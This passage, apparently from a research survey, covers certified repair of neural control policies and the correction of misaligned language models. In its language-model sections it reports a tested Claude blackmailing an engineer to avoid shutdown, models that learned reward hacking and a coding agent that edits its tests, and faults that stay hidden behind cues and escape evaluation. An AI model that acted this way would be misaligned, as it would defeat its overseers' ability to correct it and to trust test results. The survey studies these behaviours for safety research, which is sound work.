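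Lu and colleagues tested ISAR on the underwater vehicle and on Mountain Car. The table counts regions, and "unprotected" means the same random search without the logarithm or the check on protected samples:

| Task and policy | Verified | Not verified, no failure found | Failure found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater vehicle, original | 141 | 963 | 896 |
| Underwater vehicle, unprotected | 132 | 1,702 | 166 |
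| Underwater vehicle, ISAR | 173 | 1,661 | 166 |
| Mountain Car, original | 366 | 11 | 523 |
| Mountain Car, unprotected | 485 | 52 | 363 |
| Mountain Car, ISAR | 469 | 21 | 410 |

ISAR repaired 81.4% of the failed regions for the underwater vehicle and 23.5% for Mountain Car, and every region that had passed verification passed again afterwards. Without protection, the search lost 9 verified regions for the underwater vehicle and 29 for Mountain Car. Protection did not reduce the number of repairs for the underwater vehicle, but it reduced them from 189 regions to 123 for Mountain Car. Gradient ascent on the same objective made no progress because every step size tested made a protected sample fail.

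The proof covers much less than these repair rates suggest. Lu and colleagues count a region as repaired if all 100 samples succeed. The underwater vehicle gained 730 repaired regions but only 32 verified ones, and the final proof covers 9% of its starting regions. ISAR also doesn't protect regions that had no known failure but didn't pass verification. Mountain Car had 11 such regions, and the totals imply that 10 of them failed after the repair.

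The algorithm also does not ensure that protected regions will pass the final verification, because it protects only the samples during the search. In these two tests, all the protected regions passed. Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2025), in *Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation*, compared ISAR with other repair methods, including minimally deviating repair, on the same tasks. Only ISAR repaired regions without losing any that were already verified.

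### Training on counterexamples

A verifier can also supply training data. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (Boetius and Leue, 2024) proposes a loop that searches for a starting state from which the policy becomes unsafe, trains the policy to be safe from there, and searches again. The loop keeps all earlier counterexamples so that a later repair doesn't bring back an old fault. If the search never misses a counterexample and the loop ends, the final policy is safe from every starting state. But the loop may never end, because each repair can create new counterexamples.

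Training through a complete simulated run is slow, and the gradients can become unstable. Boetius and Leue therefore train a second network, the *safety critic*, to predict the worst safety score along the run from each starting state:

$$V(s_0) = \min_t\, c(s_t),$$

where $c$ is negative in unsafe states. The policy maximises its return while keeping the predicted $V$ at or above zero for every known counterexample. If the critic misses one, they correct the critic and then the policy again. The two can go round in circles if the critic forgets what was wrong with the original policy, so they suggest keeping the old unsafe runs in its training data. They have not yet tested the method in experiments.

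*Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024) also repairs two networks together, the policy and a *certificate*. A certificate is a function that, if it meets certain conditions throughout the state space, proves the policy correct. Monitors detect violations while the system runs, and the method uses these violations to repair both networks.

Other work avoids the endless loop by restricting which weights can change. *Certifiably-correct Control Policies for Safe Learning and Adaptation in Assistive Robotics* (2023) argues that fine-tuning on counterexamples can't guarantee its result because it relies on gradient descent. Its method, NNRepLayer, solves an optimisation problem for a single layer, with the safety rule as a constraint on the network's output. *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (2023) describes the same method,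 which minimises the training loss instead of the change in weights because even a small change can greatly alter behaviour.

*Safe-by-Repair* (2021) corrects a counterexample while preserving safety in a set of states where the controller was already safe. It addressed preservation before Lu and colleagues, who wrote that no earlier repair work had done so. But it applies only to networks with a two-level lattice structure.

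### Changing only the faulty cells

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) points out that the action to correct may come long before the failure. A car that is already too close to an obstacle and going too fast will hit it even if it brakes fully, so the repair has to make the car brake earlier.

Their method, ReachECO, repairs controllers that round their inputs. Rounding divides the state space into a finite number of cells, and the controller takes the same action everywhere in a cell. The repair proceeds in these stages:

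1. Follow the set of reachable states forwards until some of it may become unsafe.
2. Search for an action that avoids this. If there is none, go back one step and look for two safe actions in a row, then go back further if necessary.
3. Use a constraint solver to choose one action for each cell that satisfies all the corrections found so far, preferring actions close to the original ones.
4. Continue the analysis from the earliest step that the changes affect.

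The result is a patch that overrides the original controller in the changed cells and leaves it unchanged elsewhere. Kresse and colleagues prove that any controller ReachECO returns is safe for the period checked, and that the search always ends, though it may end without a repair. If a repair exists among the actions searched, and the verifier's approximations are tight enough to verify it, ReachECO will find it.

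They tested it on a car that follows another at constant speed, and compared it with methods that fine-tune the controller. The collision-inevitable states are those from which the car can no longer avoid hitting the one in front:

| Method | Certified safe | Time | Share of policy changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Given the collision-inevitable states* | | | |
| ReachECO | Yes | 2 s | 8% |
| Fine-tuning on counterexamples, same controllers | Yes | 25 s | 97% |
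| Fine-tuning on counterexamples, ordinary networks | Yes | 1,760 s | 48% |
| *Given only the definition of a collision* | | | |
| ReachECO | Yes | 19 s | 13% |
| STLGym | No | 47 s | 41% |

STLGym fine-tunes a policy with rewards calculated from a formal safety rule. In this test, the counterexample loops ended with a certificate, although nothing guaranteed that they would. But fine-tuning changed the action almost everywhere in the first type of controller, even though the training data included safe actions from the original policy. ReachECO also raised the controllers' average reward from 2,434 to 3,861, so its corrections didn't worsen their performance on the task.

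In another test, a simulated car had no failures in 1,000 runs, but the verifier couldn't rule out a collision at the third step. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the car then passed verification. The sampled runs rarely reached some of those cells, so they may have missed a rare fault in the original car. Alternatively, the verifier's boxes may have been too large. The certificate doesn't show which explanation is right, so some of the changes may have been unnecessary.

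### Keeping an old constraint during new training

Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, solve the converse of the amendment problem. Their policy is already safe on one task, and they want to train it on another without losing that safety. Their method finds a region of weights that is safe throughout, then keeps training inside it:

1. List every state of the old task in which some action could lead directly to an unsafe state, together with the safe actions there.
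2. Find the largest box around the original weights in which every policy chooses a safe action in every listed state. The box gives each weight its own permitted range.
3. Train on the new task with any gradient method. After each update, move any weight that has left its range back to the nearest limit.

To check a box, the method uses the range of each weight to calculate the range of each neuron's output, layer by layer. This gives the lowest total probability that any policy in the box can assign to the safe actions. If a state has $M$ safe actions, their total probability must exceed $M/(M+1)$. With three safe actions, for example, it must exceed 75%. At least one of them then has a probability above 25%, while the unsafe actions together have less than 25%, so the most likely action is safe.

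The proof therefore holds only if the agent always takes its most likely action. It also requires a finite number of states and at least one safe action in each listed state. The last condition would fail for a state in which a car is already going too fast to stop.

Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt in two small grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, the agent must reach a goal without falling into holes, and the holes move between tasks. In Poisoned Apple, it must collect good apples and avoid poisoned ones, which also move. These are averages over ten training runs:

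| World and training | Old task: dangerous states handled safely | Old task: safe runs | Old task: reward | New task: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, original policy | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Frozen Lake, ordinary fine-tuning | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple, original policy | 100% | 100% | 1.96 | −0.04 |
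| Poisoned Apple, ordinary fine-tuning | 93% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple, weight consolidation | 93% | 100% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

Elastic weight consolidation failed to preserve safety in both worlds. A large enough reward on the new task can outweigh its penalty for changing the weights, whereas SafeAdapt sets hard limits on them. The difference mattered most in Frozen Lake, because in Poisoned Apple the unsafe choices were all in states that the policies didn't reach, and no policy collected a poisoned apple on the old task. SafeAdapt also lost more than half of its reward on the old task in Poisoned Apple, because its proof covers safety but not performance. On larger Frozen Lake maps it stayed safe, though its performance on the new task fell slightly on the largest, eight-by-eight map.

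SafeAdapt can't remove the delivery robot's fault directly, because no safe box exists around a policy that is unsafe at the wet junction. But a developer could use it to protect the dry junctions during the repair. In the two-weight network from the previous section, the robot's most likely action at a dry junction is to go straight on whenever $w_1$ is below zero. The original value of $w_1$ is −4.6, so the box allows it to move by just under 4.6 in either direction and doesn't restrict $w_2$. Training at the wet junction can raise $w_1$ almost to zero, but no further. The repaired robot will therefore never turn off at a dry junction if it always takes its most likely action, but it could turn off there almost half the time if it samples its actions.

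The developer could also calculate a box after the repair, to stop later training from undoing it. This would help if someone resumed training on the original reward, which still favours the shortcut. Anisimov and colleagues tested neither use. They also note that the box may contain no policy that performs the new task well, which for an amendment means it may contain no repair.

### What the guarantees require

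Reachability analysis needs a model of how the system moves, or at least reliable limits on its motion. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) relaxes this requirement by estimating the dynamics from recorded data, then training a controller and proving it stable. It builds new controllers rather than repairing old ones, but a repair method could use the same first step. That method's proof would then depend on the quality of the estimate. SafeAdapt needs no model of the dynamics, but somebody must be able to identify every action that could lead to an unsafe state.

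The networks are also tiny by current standards. ISAR's underwater controller had two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and its Mountain Car controller had two of 16. Even so, verifying the Mountain Car controller took an average of 33 minutes per region, or about 490 hours of processor time for one pass over all 900 regions. ISAR needs one pass before the repair and one after.

More variables make the problem much harder. If a method divides each variable into 100 intervals, two variables give 10,000 cells and six give a trillion. ReachECO examines only the reachable cells, but Kresse and colleagues limited their tests to systems with few variables. They call scaling up the most important remaining challenge. A robot that acts on camera images has thousands of inputs, and none of these methods has certified a repair to such a robot's policy.

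Even a complete proof covers only the specified requirement. In the car-following test, that requirement was to avoid hitting the car in front, so the certificate would also hold for a car that braked hard enough to injure its passengers.

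## Correcting language models with targeted examples

A language model writes one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word. Its state is all the text so far, including the user's request and what the model has written, and its action is the next token. A complete answer is a trajectory. If the model works as an agent, the trajectory also includes the commands it runs and their results. A demonstration is a request paired with a good answer.

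One unwanted route is the coding agent's habit of editing the tests. Another is giving harmful advice in fluent prose. A model may answer a medical question clearly, at the right length and in a confident tone, but recommend a dangerous dose. A reader without medical training would probably count the answer as a success.

The delivery robot's makers can list its one wet junction and the dry ones, but nobody can list all the requests that a language model will receive. Developers therefore have to worry about how a correction affects answers to questions they didn't anticipate, which even a small set of examples can change a lot.

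### How narrow training spreads

Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that after they trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, it began to advocate harming people in response to questions unrelated to programming. They used the term *emergent misalignment* for this effect, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad example makes it misbehave broadly.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) showed that training on subjects other than code can also make a model broadly misaligned. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and used GPT-4o to write correct and incorrect answers. For every subject, training on the incorrect answers made the model broadly misaligned, while training on the correct ones did not. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested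 robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. A model that reasons before it answers also became misaligned after reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers.

Their explanation is that a language model learns many characters from the text it first trains on, some of them reckless or malicious. Training on bad car advice has to make bad car advice more likely, and one way to do that is to make the whole model more like such a character. They used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature for what they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Something similar happened with the delivery robot's two-weight network, where training at the wet junction also made the robot turn off at dry ones.

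The effect does not always occur. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each, and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Only two became significantly more misaligned both times, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. The misalignment also appeared late in training. In one run, the largest model had learned 93% of the insecure coding habit by step 8 of 40, when its other answers were still normal. Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping training early, which on average kept 93% of task performance. But the task was writing insecure code, so a model stopped at that point still writes insecure code and avoids only the broader misalignment. Training on other kinds of bad examples can cause broad misalignment in much smaller models, as an experiment with medical advice shows below.

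### Reversing the effect with a few correct examples

Wang and colleagues found that the misalignment was easy to reverse. They took a GPT-4o that had trained on 6,000 insecure programs and trained it further on secure ones. After 35 steps of four examples each, its misalignment score was 0.1%, which came from one ambiguous answer. Thirty-five steps on correct health advice brought the score down to 0.5%, even though the fault came from programming. (The paper gives the number of secure programs as 120 in one place and 200 in another, while 35 batches of four would make 140.)

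The model repaired with secure code later wrote less insecure code than the one repaired with health advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that examples from the original subject reverse the bad training, while examples from another subject mainly suppress its spread. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour were still above their original level after 180 steps.

They warn that their results don't show that light fine-tuning can correct other types of misalignment. Other researchers dispute how much of the rapid recovery is real, but the warning seems right even if the recovery is entirely real. GPT-4o had behaved well until a brief round of bad training, so it had good behaviour to return to, while a delivery robot that has crossed wet floors since it first learned to drive has none.

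### Correcting bad data before training

*Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) investigates which examples make correction effective. Some experiments edit the training data before a model learns from it, and others repair an already misaligned model.

For the first kind, Epifano trained a 14-billion-parameter model through a rank-1 adapter on 6,849 pieces of bad medical advice mixed with the same number of ordinary chat examples. The trained model answered 56 open-ended questions 20 times each, and a second model graded every answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment. The *misaligned-answer rate* is the share of coherent answers (those with a coherence grade above 50) that have an alignment grade below 30.

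With the mixture unchanged, this rate was 28.5%. Epifano then either deleted some of the bad answers or replaced them with corrected answers to the same questions, which another model wrote:

| Share of the bad answers changed | Deleted | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Deleting bad answers hardly helped, and the amount of bad advice left in the data doesn't explain why. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so a model with fewer examples trained on each one more often. The model with half of the bad answers deleted trained on bad answers about 4,600 times. The model with a quarter of them corrected did so about 5,100 times, yet it gave fewer misaligned answers.

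Each figure is an average of only three training runs, and the difference at 10% could be chance. But correcting a quarter of the bad answers also beat deleting them by 5.1 points in a different model, and by 14.9 points when the bad advice was financial instead of medical. On 200 medical questions that the model had not trained on, correcting a quarter of the bad answers also raised the average quality grade by 17.3 points out of 100, while deleting them raised it by 4.5. Zhang and colleagues had seen a similar contrast in robots between suppressing a fault and replacing it.

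New wording alone doesn't seem to help. When Epifano reworded a tenth of the bad answers but kept their advice, the misaligned-answer rate was 29.6%. Further versions deleted a quarter of the bad answers and added the same number of good examples from elsewhere. The last row, for comparison, corrects the bad answers themselves:

| In place of the deleted quarter | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.8% |
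| Human answers about home repairs, bicycles, the outdoors and pets | 26.3% |
| Correct answers to other medical questions | 23.1% |
| A model's answers to the same household and hobby questions | 21.8% |
| Corrected answers to the same medical questions | 19.5% |

Adding the human answers did little more than deletion alone, which is odd because most of them were presumably correct. They were accepted answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. A model's answers to the same questions did better, although the difference was not statistically clear under one of the three grading models. Epifano concludes that correct content is what matters, but these two results suggest that the style or source of the answers also plays a part. Telling the model that wrote the answers to be especially careful and avoid harm made no measurable difference.

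Correcting bad examples requires finding them first. Epifano tried *attribution* methods, which use gradients to estimate how much each training example contributed to a model's bad answers. The most promising method was tested on how well it predicted the effect of deleting groups of examples. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the actual effects on the ten groups used to select it, but −0.05 on 20 new groups. Having a model grade the advice in each example worked better and cost a few dollars. Correcting the quarter of examples with the worst grades lowered the misaligned-answer rate by 3.5 points more than correcting a random quarter.

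### Gamed tasks and uninformative exams

Epifano made the same comparison with a model that had learned to game its tasks. It trained on 605 demonstrations of reward hacking and 605 ordinary examples, then attempted 150 new tasks that it could game:

| Training data | Attempts that gamed the task |
|---|---|
| None (model before this training) | 12% |
| All the demonstrations | 71% |
| A quarter deleted | 71% |
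| A quarter replaced with honest solutions to the same tasks | 39% |
| A quarter replaced with honest solutions to other tasks | 36% |

Epifano had planned to count the replacement as a success only if it lowered the average hacking score by more than 21.3 points out of 100 compared with deletion. It lowered the score by 21.0, so the paper reports the result as unresolved. Two other limits matter more than this narrow miss. The new tasks followed the same templates as the training tasks, and the experiment only edited data before training, without trying to repair the finished model. The model also learned to cheat from demonstrations, so there was no reward for returning to cheating.

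Standard multiple-choice exams did not detect the damage to the medical models. Epifano tested 17 of them on medical and general knowledge, and on each group of tests every model stayed within one percentage point of its score before the bad training. But when a grading model scored their written medical advice, those trained on the unchanged mixture got between 36 and 40 out of 100, compared with 93 before. A developer who relied on the exams would have measured almost no regression, and almost no improvement after a correction.

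### Repairing a model that is already misaligned

The second kind of experiment starts from the misaligned medical model and trains it for another 107 steps, without any bad advice. Epifano compared three sets of 1,712 examples with answers of similar length. A stricter grading model than the one in the exam comparison scored the medical answers:

| Further training | Misaligned answers | Quality of medical answers |
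|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | about 22 |
| Ordinary chat | 14.9% | 60.2 |
| Correct answers to other medical questions | 2.5% | 72.7 |
| Corrected answers to the original questions | 2.4% | 75.0 |
| *Model before the bad training* | 0.6% | 85.5 |

Correct answers to other medical questions worked as well as corrected answers to the original ones. Someone without the data that caused the misalignment could therefore repair the model if they knew which subject the data covered.

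Training on ordinary chat achieved about half of the reduction. It may have done no better because the model could already predict the chat answers and so had little to learn from them. The training loss on those examples started low and barely fell, whereas on the medical examples it started more than twice as high and fell further.

None of the repairs fully restored the quality of the medical answers. The best two left it 10.5 and 12.8 points below the original, even though the model had almost stopped giving misaligned answers to the open-ended questions.

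The 2.4% is hard to compare with the 14.1% that came from correcting half of the data in advance, because in that earlier experiment the model kept training on the other half of the bad advice until the last step. Epifano did not test whether the repair lasts through further training, or whether the misbehaviour returns under prompts that resemble the bad data.

### Setting the scope of a correction

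Developers want these repairs to generalize, but other corrections should apply only in certain situations. For example, a user might want no emojis in emails to a manager but not mind them in messages to friends.

Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, developed an early method for such cases, called C3PO. It turns a single sentence of feedback into training data. Suppose a user wants the model to answer specific Python coding questions with code only and no explanation:

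1. **List the relevant subjects.** A strong general model, GPT-4 in their experiments, suggests kinds of request to which the feedback might apply.
2. **Write requests inside the scope,** such as one for a basic queue in Python.
3. **Write requests just outside it.** These look similar but shouldn't change, such as a question about whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing.
4. **Add unrelated requests** from a general collection, such as a question about the Haitian revolution.
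5. **Record the current model's answers** to all of them.
6. **Revise the answers inside the scope.** The current model rewrites them to follow the feedback.
7. **Train on everything,** with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\text{inside}) + \lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\text{unrelated}) + \lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\text{just outside}).$$

The first term is the DPO loss, with each revised answer preferred to the original. The other two terms are supervised fine-tuning on the model's own earlier answers, which is a form of replay. The requests just outside the scope show where the correction should stop. For the delivery robot, these would be dry junctions with a shiny floor.

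Stephan and colleagues tested C3PO with 100 pieces of feedback on a 7-billion-parameter model. The first column below shows how much better the model followed the feedback where it applied, with 1 as the best possible score. The second shows how much its behaviour changed where the feedback didn't apply, and should be 0:

| Method | Followed where it applies | Changed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
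| Same, but reason first about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Cloning the revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Same, with replay of the original answers | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| DPO on the revised answers | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Putting the feedback in the prompt worked best where the feedback applied, but it also changed many answers that should have stayed the same. C3PO was somewhat less effective where the feedback applied, but avoided most of these unwanted changes. DPO alone did badly both at applying the feedback and at leaving other answers unchanged, although it used the same pairs of answers as C3PO. A possible reason is that, as described earlier, the DPO loss can fall while the model drifts towards answers outside the pair.

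They also tried a stricter form of replay, which trained the model to match the original model's probability for every possible next token instead of training only on the original model's recorded answers. The model then followed the feedback much less well. On average, both forms push the model in the same direction, because the recorded answers are samples from those probabilities. Matching the probabilities directly does this more precisely, which apparently left the model too little freedom to change, as a heavy KL anchor does.

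C3PO depends on GPT-4 to work out what the user meant. If GPT-4 wrongly decides that a request for Python debugging help falls outside the scope of the user's feedback, training will preserve the explanations that the user wanted to remove.

Later work has examined why fine-tuning produces a broad change in a model rather than a narrow one. Epifano cites research on emergent misalignment by Soligo and colleagues (2026), which found that a model can learn to give bad advice on one subject only, but that this requires an added KL penalty. The broad solution was more stable and efficient. The selective anchor of Zhao and colleagues and the null-space updates of Niu and colleagues, both described earlier, also limit where a change can take effect.

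The effect of fine-tuning also depends on a model's earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their *model spec*, a written description of how a model should behave, before fine-tuning them. Two models could then learn different values from identical fine-tuning, depending on the spec in the documents. The same examples can therefore affect a different range of behaviour in different models, and a developer can't tell that range from the examples alone.

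### Training on reasons

A correction may also be too narrow. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) worked on a fault in the company's model, Claude. In fictional tests, Claude acted as an agent that could pursue its goal by unethical means. In one test, it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across three such tests.

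Researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar situations in which the assistant behaved well. This lowered the rate of unwanted behaviour only to 15%. They then produced new answers using an extra instruction, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to oppose deception, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant behaved equally well in both sets of answers, but in the new set it usually explained its ethical reasons. Training on the best version of the new set lowered the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much data lowered it to about 1%.

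A very different dataset did as well with a twenty-eighth of that larger amount. In it, the user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the assistant never has to resist temptation. The result depended on the quality of the advice. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's *constitution*, a statement of how Claude should behave and why, and without this step the rate was 19%.

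Training on the advice also generalised better. The model trained on it did best in an automated audit of many kinds of misbehaviour, whereas training on cases like the test had not improved the audit results. Kutasov and colleagues point out that training on cases like the test is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

Epifano, by contrast, found no benefit from asking for extra care in the corrections. But those answers were about topics such as bicycles and pets, which rarely involve an ethical choice that needs explaining. Claude's fault was a bad choice under pressure, and giving reasons in such cases may help the model work out what to do in situations the examples don't cover.

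The slow progress with plain examples also contrasts with GPT-4o, which was re-aligned in 35 steps. Kutasov and colleagues attribute Claude's fault mainly to its safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations rather than work with tools. If so, GPT-4o only had to return to its earlier behaviour, while Claude had to extend its good behaviour to situations its training had missed. Claude's problem may be the harder and more common one. Writing for another Anthropic team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) said that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change it only in narrow contexts.

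Small sets of examples can have a large effect when they are chosen through careful search. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had proposed and tested methods on its own and found corrections for ten faults, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. Claude worked on one fault at a time, and the experimenters rejected any method that harmed the model's general abilities. The best methods also worked on tests that Claude had not seen during its search.

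In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours correcting an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, that had not yet received most of its alignment training. The best of more than 50 attempts used just over 2,000 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through the full training, closed 72%. But Anthropic checked for harm to only a fixed list of abilities, and did not test whether the corrections would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

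## Testing whether the behaviour is gone or only hidden

An agent that passes every test after a correction may still have its old fault. The tests may omit the situations that trigger it, or later training may bring it back. Most of the evidence comes from language models, because experimenters can give a model a fault on purpose, correct it and then look for what remains.

### What a clean score can mean

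Suppose the repaired delivery robot goes round the wet floor in every test. The old tendency may have gone. It may still be in the weights, with a stronger new habit on top of it. Or the robot may go round only in situations like the tests. Two further observations help to tell these apart:

| What happened to the tendency | In contexts like the original fault | After further harmless training |
|---|---|---|
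| Removed | Robot goes round | Robot goes round |
| Overlaid by a new default | Robot goes round | Robot starts crossing again |
| Confined to some contexts | Robot crosses in some of them | Either |

The last column needs a control, because later training can also teach the fault from scratch. If a robot that never crossed the wet floor starts crossing it after the same training, a repaired robot's relapse can't be used to tell whether the repair removed the behaviour or only hid it.

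The two-weight network from earlier shows how a fault can become confined to some contexts. Let $x$ now be 1 when the corridor lights are on and 0 when they are off, and suppose the developers repair the robot at the wet junction only during the day, when the lights are on. As before, both weights rise by 4.6. The robot now goes round 99% of the time with the lights on, but only 50% of the time with them off. Daytime tests would show an almost complete repair.

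### Faults that need a cue

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, looked for this effect in language models. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it broadly misaligned, and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of ordinary helpful chat, as a developer might do to repair it. They then asked it eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, 100 times each. One version of the test had no system prompt, and the other had a system prompt telling the model to write its answer inside a Python string, which resembled the insecure code in format but was unrelated to the questions.

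After training on 10,000 chat examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With the coding prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times as many. GPT-4o without any of this fine-tuning gave none with the same prompt.

Each rate comes from at most 2,400 answers across three training runs, so the comparison is roughly ten misaligned answers against one. That would be weak evidence on its own, but Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-4.1, with a different set of chat data, and in DeepSeek-V3.1 after training on about 43,000 chat examples.

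The remaining fault was small, though. Dubiński and colleagues cite earlier results in which GPT-4o, trained on insecure code alone, gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, or 65% when the prompt evoked programming. The prompts may differ, but the chat training evidently removed most of the fault, even in the coding context.

Mixing the bad data with good data left far more of it. In a separate experiment, Dubiński and colleagues put insecure code and ordinary chat into a single training set:

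| Model and share of insecure code | Misaligned, standard questions | Misaligned, coding prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

These models were trained on bad code and good chat together, so they could fit both by behaving badly when a prompt looked like code and well otherwise. In the first experiment, by contrast, the chat examples began after the bad examples had stopped, so nothing kept reinforcing the bad behaviour. Because these models were never repaired, their high rates are better evidence about leaving some bad data in a training set than about repairing a finished model.

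The cue can also be a topic. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip. Its score on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of truthfulness, didn't fall.

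More misalignment remained in a more realistic setting. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks and become broadly misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues report that safety training on chat-like prompts brought misalignment on chat-like tests to zero, but that up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained on some tests where the models worked as agents. This fits Anthropic's explanation that Claude's blackmail problem was a gap left by safety training on conversations.

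### Choosing the contexts

Dubiński and colleagues knew which cues to try because they had chosen the bad data. A developer who doesn't know where a fault came from has to guess the cues, and some aren't obvious. For example, after training on a mixture that included bad security advice, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers when users asked it to explain things as if to a complete beginner.

*Inoculation prompting*, which can produce even stranger cues, adds an instruction to the bad training examples that excuses the behaviour, so that the model associates the behaviour with the instruction and behaves well without it. Dubiński and colleagues used it on a dataset in which 90 answers matched Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Most of the resulting models never or almost never claimed to be Hitler without the instruction, but nearly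 always did with it. An instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters also produced the claim at a substantial rate.

Some contexts are more likely than others to reveal a hidden fault. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained each model on bad examples from one subject (medicine, finance or sport) and one task (advising, tutoring, criticising or summarising). Misalignment spread more strongly to the same task in another subject than to another task in the same subject. If the original fault was bad medical advice, financial advice is therefore a better place to look for it than medical summaries.

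Askin and colleagues also had a language model rate how much room each prompt left for an answer that was harmful but made sense. "I've had enough of my husband. What should I do?" leaves plenty of room, while a question about whether washing a steak makes it tough leaves little. Prompts with more room produced more misaligned answers, so a lack of misaligned answers to prompts with little room is weak evidence that the behaviour is gone.

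Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that fine-tuning shifted a network's internal activity in similar directions on training and test prompts. The shifts tended to be more alike where the two kinds of prompt had produced overlapping activity before fine-tuning. A developer who still has the original training prompts could also use that overlap to choose test prompts, although they didn't test this.

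### The dispute over answer length

Wang and colleagues re-aligned GPT-4o in 35 training steps. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues question whether such quick recoveries are real. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples were enough to re-align it, and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice.

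They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the second round of risky advice misaligned the model again. They conclude that the apparently rapid re-alignment largely disappears once they control for length.

Rao and colleagues' results clearly show only that the length-matched model lost its resistance to becoming misaligned again. The model still re-aligned, and they don't say how much longer it took. They also tested only one model, mostly on one subject, and measured misalignment with 50 answers to each of eight questions.

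Epifano's repair of the misaligned medical model is a useful comparison because Epifano used the same Qwen model and told the model that wrote the corrections to stay within 25% of the length of the bad answers. Corrected answers still worked much better than ordinary chat, so length can't explain the whole recovery. But Epifano used 1,712 examples and didn't expose the repaired model to bad advice again, so the experiment doesn't show that 40 examples are enough or that the repair lasts.

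Askin and colleagues also re-aligned misaligned models and found that good examples from almost any subject and task brought misalignment close to zero. They don't report matching the lengths of the good and bad answers, so this result is open to Rao and colleagues' objection.

Answer length can distort the test as well as the training. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) examined a model whose answers became about a tenth as long after training on style. Automatic detectors found a difference of about 22 percentage points between how often the model's answers disclosed something before and after the training. When the experimenters assigned both versions the same answer length, the difference was 3 to 5 points for longer answers and undetectable for shorter ones. A correction that shortens a model's answers could similarly seem to remove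 a fault by leaving less room for it.

### Harmless training after the correction

Developers often keep training a model after correcting it, for example to make it better at programming. This further training may undo the correction, even if the new data contains nothing harmful.

Refusal training is a good test case. After its first stage of training, a language model often answers harmful requests, and developers correct this by training it to refuse. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, took models that refused nearly all harmful requests and fine-tuned them on 100 harmless examples. In the worst case, 85.7% of harmful requests then received an unsafe answer. Choosing examples whose gradients conflicted less with safety didn't prevent this. Low-rank adapters reduced the damage, but less so as the amount of data grew.

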